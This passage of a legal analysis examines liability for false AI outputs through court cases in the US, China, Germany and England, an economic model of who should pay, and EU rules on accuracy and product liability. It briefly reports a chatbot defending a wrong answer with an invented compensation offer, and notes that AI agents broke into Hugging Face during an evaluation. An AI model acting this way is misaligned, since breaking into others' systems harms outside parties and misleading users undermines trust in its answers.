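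*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a court in the US state of Georgia in May 2025, concerned a developer. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that, after repeated attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's treasurer and had been accused of embezzling from it. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the real lawsuit contained no such accusation, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

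The court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds that Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.
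- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce hallucination were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked for a retraction.

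Walters had argued that it was negligent to release a system that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability. That is a fair objection to the argument as Walters put it, but a claimant could argue more narrowly that the developer had left out a specific precaution. A possible example, from a later paper by Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, is penalising wrong answers in tests. The claimant would still need evidence that this change would probably have prevented the false statement.

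Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it gives only limited guidance. He also points out that measuring OpenAI against industry practice favours the company, because it largely sets that practice. A smaller developer may struggle to keep up.

### A chatbot's promise to pay 100,000 yuan

In early 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When he corrected the error, the chatbot generated more text defending its answer, along with an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

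The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) calls the case China's first on a provider's liability for hallucination. The judges held that the promise to pay did not bind the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and nothing suggested that the developer had used the chatbot to communicate an intention to pay. They also held that Liang could not reasonably rely on such text as a commitment.

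The court then rejected strict product liability. It classed the chatbot as a service because its output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect, and it thought strict liability would hold back innovation. Liang therefore had to prove fault. The judges described a duty of care that varies with the use:

- The developer must apply stricter review to harmful or illegal content, but need not guarantee that every ordinary answer is accurate.
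- It must show prominent notices that the output comes from AI and may be wrong, with specific warnings on questions that affect safety or property.
- It must use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry, and stronger ones in fields such as health care and counselling.

The developer had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found these measures sufficient, and Liang had suffered no actual loss in any case. Neither side appealed.

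Air Canada's chatbot also offered money that the company did not want to pay, but its offer was easier to believe because a passenger has good reason to think that an airline's website states its refund policy. The offer to Liang appeared in the middle of an argument about a campus. The legal claims also differed. Moffatt recovered because a careless statement had led to a purchase, and did not have to show that the airline had agreed to the refund.

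### False statements about someone who never used the system

The strongest claims against developers have come from people and companies that AI systems have falsely described to others. In January 2026, Google searches for a German publisher's name and a word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary Google displays with its search results. The overview stated that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. The publisher and a related company said the system had confused them with unconnected businesses. Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed the publisher's name.

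In an interim judgment of 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, some of which came from real customer complaints. If that were right, Google would be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, as with ordinary search results under German law.

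PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court based its decision on three arguments. AI Overviews are written in Google's own words, the one in this case included claims that appeared in none of its sources, and treating it like a search result would leave victims with no remedy. The third argument is the most persuasive, because if none of the linked websites made the accusation, the accused publisher has nobody to sue except Google.

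Vetrugno gives a further reason in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. German courts had spared search engines a broad duty to monitor because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but the Munich judges thought nobody needs an AI Overview in the same way, since the links already make the information navigable. Vetrugno thinks the Munich and Hamm rulings, along with 2025 decisions in Frankfurt and Hamburg, are converging on the same principle. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) more cautiously describes an emerging debate. Google told reporters that the Munich decision was not yet final, and Security Management reports that Google planned to appeal.

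A Chinese appeal court has also ruled against a developer. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the court held the company liable for false information that harmed a person's reputation, but did not apply strict liability. This is probably the case in the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), in which the search company Baidu's AI falsely stated that a lawyer had gone to prison. If so, the result is compatible with the Hangzhou ruling. Both courts required fault, but the lawyer had suffered real damage and had not chosen to ask a chatbot anything.

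American courts have not yet developed the law on claimants who can prove losses. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. Walters lost partly because he could not show damage, which Wolf River could do with evidence of the cancelled contracts. It would still have to prove fault, and Google could point to its safeguards, as OpenAI did.

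### What a warning achieves

Most chatbots display a notice that the output may contain mistakes. Its legal value has varied widely:

| Ruling | Defendant's role | What could have alerted the reader | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Deployer | A link to the correct rule | None |
| Hamm | Deployer | General knowledge that AI makes mistakes; correct profiles elsewhere on the site | The claim succeeded in full |
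| *Walters* | Developer | Repeated warnings, which the journalist had seen | Helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault |
| Hangzhou | Developer | Prominent notices in several places | Counted as part of reasonable care |
| Munich | Developer and deployer | Links to sources, but no visible warning | The chance to check was no defence |

A warning protects a company mainly by making it less reasonable for the reader to believe the output. This defence works against a claimant like Liang, who read the notices himself, but is weaker against one like the Munich publisher, who agreed to nothing and whose customers may believe the accusation despite the warning. In *Walters*, the warnings helped the company because the only reader had taken them seriously.

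The purpose for which a company offers a chatbot also matters. An airline that offers one to answer questions about its fares can hardly expect customers to look up every answer elsewhere, since that would make the chatbot pointless. A general notice also doesn't help customers judge which answers are more likely to be right, because it appears beside true and false answers alike.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight. As people trust AI systems more and use them in professional decisions, it becomes harder to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take the output as fact. A developer that advertises its model as reliable enough for legal or medical work would find it awkward to tell a court that users shouldn't have believed the output.

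Warnings explain only some of the differences between the rulings. The German claimants sought an injunction, which a German court can grant without finding that anyone was careless. Walters and Liang sought damages but had lost no money. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai concludes from a group of recent cases that courts increasingly hold AI companies responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. That seems right if it means developers must take reasonable precautions, but *Walters* and the Hangzhou case show that a developer that takes ordinary precautions can win.

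### How English law would treat the same claims

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on liability for AI harms. As Slaughter and May summarise it, existing law can be extended gradually to cover these harms. An AI tool is not a person, so a company isn't liable for the tool's wrongs as it is for an employee's. But it can be liable for its own carelessness or an employee's careless use of the tool. A professional could be negligent for failing to check outputs, and perhaps for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

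When a chatbot makes a false statement, the taskforce would ask whether the company presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A business that puts one on its website probably does, which suggests that Moffatt would have won in England too. A person who merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing whether it is true, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. The taskforce thinks a court considering carelessness should look at decisions about design, testing and deployment, because false output does not by itself prove negligence.

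Defamation law is less favourable to careful companies. Liability depends on who "published" the statement, and the taskforce suggests that a company could be a publisher if a person reviewed the output. A company that checks for errors could therefore take on liability it would otherwise have avoided. The incentive to skip review is limited, though, because a company that uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business could also be liable.

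Under English law, a claimant must also show serious harm to reputation. Tedone notes that this would be hard on facts like those in *Walters*, where one person read the statement and did not believe it. Chatbots make such harm harder to prove, because each user may get a different answer and the claimant may never learn how many people saw the false one. The developer's records could help show how many did, if the developer kept them and the court ordered it to disclose them.

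### Contracts that pass the liability on

The taskforce's analysis matters most where no contract allocates the risk. Developers and deployers usually have a contract, and the developer often writes it. The terms may cap the developer's liability, exclude its responsibility for inaccurate output or require the deployer to cover claims by others. A small clinic that rents a chatbot has little power to change these terms.

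In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights through AI.

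The government had two months to respond. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The committee's main proposal therefore has no date.

The committee's principle is sound, but it doesn't always make the developer liable. Air Canada was better placed than any outside firm to know its refund rules. Contracts can also shift liability to the developer. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI software.

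### When making the user liable helps

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use an economic model to work out who should pay. Their "operator" is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses an AI system to choose between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client. The model has five steps:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in reliability and sets a price. Buyers know the general state of the technology but cannot see this investment.
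2. The expert decides whether to buy the system.
3. The system recommends for or against the risky option. If its information is sound, the recommendation is right. If it hallucinates, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
4. The expert can pay to check the recommendation. A check catches some hallucinations and never condemns a sound answer.
5. The expert chooses. If the risky option turns out badly, a third party suffers harm and the expert's reputation also suffers.

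If the expert is liable, they bear the full cost of a mistake and so check exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to invest in reliability, because buyers won't pay extra for reliability they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests to reduce the compensation it pays, but the expert risks only their reputation and may accept a recommendation they should have checked.

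Operator liability can therefore be better only if it makes experts do worthwhile checks that they would otherwise skip. If experts would not check even under this rule, it removes the developer's incentive without any benefit.

The table applies the model to values from one of De Chiara and colleagues' illustrations. The risky option is worth 4 units but turns out badly in 30% of cases, when the third party loses 20 and the expert loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. "Reliability" is the share of recommendations based on sound information before the developer invests. Results are per 1,000 cases.

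| Reliability | Who is liable | Does the expert check? | People harmed | Total gain after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Yes | 15 | 1,120 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 55 | 987 |
| 80% | Expert | Yes | 6 | 2,044 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 16 | 2,189 |
| 90% | Expert | No | 15 | 2,360 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 3 | 2,601 |

At 50% reliability, checking prevents so much harm that making the expert liable is better. At 90%, even a liable expert would not find checking worthwhile, so developer liability is better on both counts. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best liability rule may change as the technology improves.

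The middle rows show that at 80% reliability, developer liability gives the larger total but harms ten more people. The total is larger because experts save the cost of checking and no longer discard correct recommendations. This counts as an improvement in the model because victims are assumed to receive full compensation. Like Learned Hand's formula, the model ignores who bears the loss, and a patient might reasonably prefer avoiding an injury to being compensated for it.

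Several other assumptions matter:

- **Everyone can pay.** If the liable party is insolvent, the victim gets nothing and the incentive weakens.
- **Experts judge the system's reliability correctly.** The model has no automation bias. It also takes the quality of checking as given, although clinicians who review AI-written notes may miss most of the flawed ones. If a check caught only a quarter of hallucinations, a liable expert would find checking worthwhile only at reliabilities between about 33% and 68%. With the original value the range is 14% to 89%.
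- **Buyers cannot see the developer's investment.** If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and operator liability would produce both the right investment and the right amount of checking.

That last result gives regulators a reason to make developers publish trustworthy error rates. Good disclosure would make it fairer to hold a deployer responsible, because the deployer could choose a more reliable system.

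De Chiara and colleagues also consider making experts liable unless they checked, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, but experts may check only to shift liability to the developer, even when checking isn't worthwhile. A court would also need better proof than a signature that the expert had checked.

The model fits some chatbot cases better than others. Riehl was an operator who checked the output and caught the error, so the false accusation against Walters did little harm. Air Canada could not review each answer before a customer read it, but it could test the chatbot beforehand and filter its answers, and liability gives it a reason to do so. People who read an AI Overview usually face no liability for believing it and may never check it. Here the model supports putting liability on the developer, as the Munich court did.

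### Insurers' exclusions and American proposals

Liability compensates people only if the liable company can pay, and many companies rely on insurance for that. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A deployer whose insurer adopts one may have to pay the damages itself if its chatbot defames someone. That gives a large company a stronger reason to test its chatbot, but someone harmed by a small company's chatbot could win a judgment and be unable to collect it. An insurer that offered cover on condition of regular testing would do more to encourage testing and compensate people than one that excluded the risk.

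In the United States, existing law still has to settle most of these disputes. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over harms that claimants link to ChatGPT, according to Axios. The lawyer Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can settle many such disputes. Axios adds that a model's developer, a cloud company, a business that customised the system and the user may all share responsibility, and that open models make this responsibility harder to divide.

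The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put more of the burden on developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would clearly cover an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer. Whether a false sentence about someone like Walters counts as an "action" would depend on the final wording. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

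## European Union law: accuracy duties and liability without fault

The American bills remain proposals, but the European Union already has laws on AI accuracy and liability. The AI Act of 2024 sets accuracy requirements for some systems, which apply before anyone is harmed. The new Product Liability Directive entitles some people injured by defective systems to compensation, even if nobody was careless. Data protection law covers false information about individuals. The three laws leave gaps, and a falsehood that causes only financial loss can fall outside all of them.

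### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act's accuracy duties apply only to *high-risk systems*, and a system can become one in two ways. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including policing, recruitment, border control and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, if the product already needs certification by an outside body. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, in which four articles bear directly on false outputs:

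- **Article 13** requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system was in testing, what accuracy to expect and which known circumstances could reduce it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or ignore an output.
- **Article 15** requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. The developer must declare that level and the measures behind it.
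- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee it must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 73 also requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national regulator, normally within 15 days. The deadline is ten days if somebody may have died because of the system, and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A false answer that costs a customer a few hundred euros is therefore not a serious incident. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data when they report a serious incident.

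Article 13 would have helped the schools that bought weapon detectors because of a slogan. But neither it nor Article 15 sets a minimum accuracy. Under Article 9, developers must test a system against thresholds they have defined in advance and that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". So the developer chooses the thresholds, though a regulator can challenge them. If a company decides that 98% accuracy is enough for its recruitment software, an employer with 50,000 applicants can expect 1,000 wrong judgments, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is too many.

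Leaving out a number makes sense because the same error rate could be excellent for one task and reckless for another. The Act also requires developers to take account of the state of the art, so an error rate that is acceptable today may not be in three years. But the required accuracy will remain uncertain for everyone until regulators and courts have decided some cases.

The oversight duty has a different weakness. Developers must enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but radiologists and pathologists in the experiments followed wrong suggestions even when they had the skill to reject them. Article 14 doesn't require developers or deployers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It requires verification only when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU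 or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

### How far standards have defined "appropriate"

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write technical standards meant to turn these general duties into something a developer can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and can have it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows a listed standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators assume it has met the duties the standard covers.

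The standard on quality management, EN 18286, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the procedures a company should have, such as those for testing and record-keeping, but a company could follow sound procedures and still sell a system that is wrong too often.

The accuracy standard is unfinished. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German standards body's project page, lists a draft on accuracy and robustness dated January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate part and describes a document that is "not specific to any particular sector". A standard for every sector can hardly set a single error rate, so it is more likely to explain how to choose, measure and report error rates. That would at least make it harder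 to advertise a "severe hallucination rate" without defining "severe".

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by skipping the final vote on important drafts if the earlier consultation had a positive outcome. Comments from that consultation would go into the next version of the standard. The bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. It gets standards to developers sooner, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

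The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, calls for more openness. The request is reasonable, because a committee's choice of accuracy measure could decide whether a developer is presumed to have met a legal duty.

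### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties should have applied from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to prove "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed method, and perhaps before their regulator existed. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. The law firm Lewis Silkin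 (2026) pointed out that the duties have not changed and that preparing for them takes considerable time.

The argument against the delay is that the systems are already in use. A duty that starts in December 2027 does not help someone whom recruitment software wrongly rejected earlier that year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

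A second concession, for systems already on the market, may matter more than the new dates. The rules cover a system that was on the market before its start date only if the developer later changes its design significantly. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, selling one unit is enough to protect every later unit of the same model. A developer could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and sell the unchanged design for years without meeting the accuracy duties. Language models change too often to benefit much from this, but an unchanged camera system could. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

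The missing standards are a better reason to postpone Article 15 than to postpone the other duties. A deployer does not need a European standard to put a trained person with real authority in charge of a system, and a developer that has already measured its error rate could disclose it now, so lawmakers could have let those duties start on time. Article 73 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

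### An invented police force and an invented match

Suppose a police force in an EU country is preparing for a visit by a foreign football club. An analyst asks a general-purpose chatbot when the club last played in the country, and the chatbot's answer describes a match that never took place. The force cites the match in a report recommending a ban on away supporters.

Annex III has five entries on law enforcement, and the question does not seem to fit any of them:

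| Use listed in Annex III | Why the question falls outside |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime | It concerns a match, not a person |
| Lie detectors and similar tools | The chatbot is not judging whether anybody is truthful |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution | There is no criminal case, and the chatbot supplies information without evaluating it |
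| Assessing a person's risk of offending | The analyst has not asked about any individual |
| Profiling a person while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime | The same |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading. They exclude search tools from the entry on evidence. Under them, a system that predicts danger areas at a sports event would not be high-risk if it uses no personal data. A claim about a club's supporters as a group is not profiling, as long as nobody applies it to individuals.

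Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do appear in Annex III. A developer can claim the exemption if the system only:

1. performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
2. improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
3. detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
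4. prepares for an assessment, for example by searching or indexing.

Looking up a fixture resembles the fourth, because it adds a fact to a decision that people make later. Drafting the recommendation to ban supporters would not qualify, since the Commission's draft excludes any output that evaluates the particular case. But the exemption matters only if the system falls within Annex III, and this use does not.

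The chatbot's marketing complicates the answer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so on a literal reading the force would have duties even when an analyst asked about football, as would a bakery that used the same chatbot to write menus. A court would probably avoid that result by limiting the deployer's duties to high-risk uses, but the draft does not settle this. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

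If the analyst instead asks the chatbot to rank named supporters by how likely they are to be violent, the use is high-risk, and no exemption is available because it involves profiling. The Act would prohibit a ranking based on profiling alone. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a user who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may take on the developer's obligations under Article 25. A force that ignored a clear exclusion in the chatbot's terms could then be responsible for the accuracy of a model it cannot inspect or retrain.

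So the football question most likely triggers no high-risk duty. The force must still take measures to support its staff's *AI literacy*, their understanding of what such tools can and cannot do. This duty already applies to all deployers, but since July it has not required them to reach any particular standard. Even if the high-risk rules had applied, the analyst might still have missed the error. The analyst could not have told from a declared accuracy of 97% that the answer about this match was among the 3% that were wrong, and no article would have required anyone to check the match against a fixture list.

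Other dangerous uses fall outside the accuracy duties. Under the Commission's draft, the law-enforcement entries don't cover weapon detection because it looks for objects, not people. The education entries don't cover it either, since the one on student behaviour concerns cheating in tests. A research assistant is high-risk when it is for judges but not when it is sold to lawyers. An AI scribe usually isn't covered unless its functions make it a medical device that needs outside certification. The Act also leaves out purely military systems and most tools used solely for cybersecurity.

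Regulators will be able to fine companies that breach the high-risk duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

### Software as a product

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability, as the 1985 rules do. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

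The directive settles an old dispute over whether software is a product by listing it as one, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, classed a chatbot as a service. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

An update that substantially changes a product counts as a new release. The next major version of a chatbot launched years ago could therefore come under the new rules.

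The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, component makers and importers. A patient who wants compensation from a hospital that merely used a defective system will usually have to prove negligence under national law. But the hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system.

### Defects and how to prove them

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the company presented it, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after release and whether it met safety rules. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the courts must also consider any failure to do so. That last factor would be more useful to a student shot with a gun that a weapon detector had missed than to a student whom police handcuffed after a false alarm.

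Warnings count for less than they did in the American and Chinese chatbot cases. They form part of the product's presentation, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence will be hard to use for hallucination, which developers have studied and measured for years.

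Proof is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's model. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and it adds three presumptions:

- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
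- **Causation.** If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. Suppose software that calculates drug doses recommends ten times the right amount, and a doctor approves the dose. The injured patient asks for the system's logs, and the company ignores a court order to disclose them. The court therefore presumes that the software was defective. Because poisoning is a typical result of an overdose, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The doctor's failure to notice the error does not reduce what the company owes the patient, although the company may try to recover part of the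 money from the hospital.

The presumption about safety rules connects the directive to the AI Act, because a patient who shows that a high-risk system fell short of Article 15 would probably benefit from it. But the patient would have to prove that the system's accuracy was not "appropriate", which is hard without a standard. Until the AI Act's delayed duties start, there is no such breach to prove, so the delay also affects victims' claims.

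### Which losses count

Under the directive, individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product, unless the property is used exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work. They can also claim for money lost because of such damage, such as an injured patient's lost wages.

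The directive does not cover *pure financial loss*, meaning loss that does not result from injury or damage of this kind. A traveller who buys an expensive ticket because an airline's chatbot described a refund that didn't exist would get nothing. Someone who loses clients after a chatbot falsely calls them a fraudster would also get nothing, because damage to reputation is not on the list. The preamble also rules out claims based only on discrimination or a breach of privacy.

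The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, and the 1985 rules were written for dangers such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes. There is also a practical reason to limit liability without fault. An injury usually affects a few people, but thousands may rely on one false statement about a company or a share price, and their losses can spread to others. A manufacturer liable for all these losses, even when it was not at fault, could owe an unlimited amount. Contract, negligence and defamation law restrict such claims by making liability depend, respectively, on what the defendant promised, whether it was careless or whether the statement did serious harm.

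For AI systems that produce text, though, the exclusion rules out claims for much of the harm they typically do. If a language model falsely states in a house survey that the roof is sound, a buyer who overpays as a result has no claim under the directive. If the roof then falls on the buyer, the injury does count as damage. Limiting strict liability to physical harm is defensible, but the directive will therefore matter much more for medical software and machines than for chatbots.

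### Whether a false answer is a defect or mere information

Even a physical injury may not be enough for liability, because information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product according to the directive's preamble. The EU Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion about printed text in June 2021, in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20).

An Austrian newspaper printed a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain with a covering of grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher for €4,400. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper. The reader could still bring a claim on other grounds, such as negligence.

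A developer could argue that a chatbot giving the same advice is in the same position, because the user reads a sentence, decides to believe it and applies the horseradish. It would be strange if the publisher of a misprint were liable only when at fault, while the developer of a chatbot were liable without fault for the same wording and the same injury.

The opposing argument is that a language model generates its text, unlike a newspaper, which carries text that somebody else wrote, so a false answer is a result of how the software works. The preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". It also extends strict liability to digital services that a product depends on, such as the traffic data in a navigation system, which is information. If informational outputs could never be a defect, software that reads scans or calculates doses would rarely be defective,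 even though safety is the reason for regulating it.

The second argument seems stronger for systems with a specific safety function. A patient is entitled to expect dosing software to calculate doses safely, and a wrong number is a failure of the software. The argument seems weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about home remedies, which is close to the situation in KRONE, and people may be entitled to expect less of it. The company's marketing could matter, since people are more likely to trust a chatbot sold as a health adviser. KRONE interpreted the old directive, which did not list software, so the court will have to decide how far its reasoning applies to the new one.

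### National laws and the December deadline

A directive works through national laws, so a claimant has to check the law of the country concerned. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws. The German cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 that was due to take effect on that date.

Claimants would be worse off in a state that missed the deadline for transposing the directive, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite a statute that clearly excludes software. A claimant might sue the government for the failure to transpose, but that is slower and harder than suing the manufacturer. On the points the directive covers, states cannot give consumers more or less protection than it does, except where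 it allows them to, so national laws should end up similar.

### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of the losses that product liability leaves out, because it covered any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss. Claimants would still have had to prove fault under national law, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, if this was reasonably likely and the claimant had shown both the fault and that the output caused the damage.

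The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over AI liability rules in the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

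Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act does not provide compensation and its main duties do not yet apply. But the comparison with a charger is also misleading, because a charger that burns someone is already subject to strict liability, and from December a defective AI system that injures someone should be too. The withdrawn directive would not have extended strict liability to lost money or damaged reputations.

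The directive proposed in 2022 would also have done little for people like the excluded football supporters. Its preamble left out cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then decided what to do. The Commission reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human decision in the usual way. The West Midlands affair suggests this was too optimistic, because it took two inquiries to establish how one AI-generated claim had reached a police report. A revived directive would need to give claimants access to evidence in these cases too.

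Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI. The AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and the Product Liability Directive covers only products that a company has released or put into service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A new act could make a developer liable for such a break-in without proof of negligence, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether an outside company could recover its financial losses.

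### Accuracy under data protection law

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required personal data to be accurate, whether or not the use is high-risk. Under Article 5, an organisation that handles data about a person must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase anything inaccurate without delay. Article 16 gives the person a right to correction. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

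noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has tested these rules with two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block the information, but only by filtering out everything about that person. This is the same kind of arbitrary fact that Kalai and colleagues used to explain hallucination, and there may be no single stored entry that an engineer could change.

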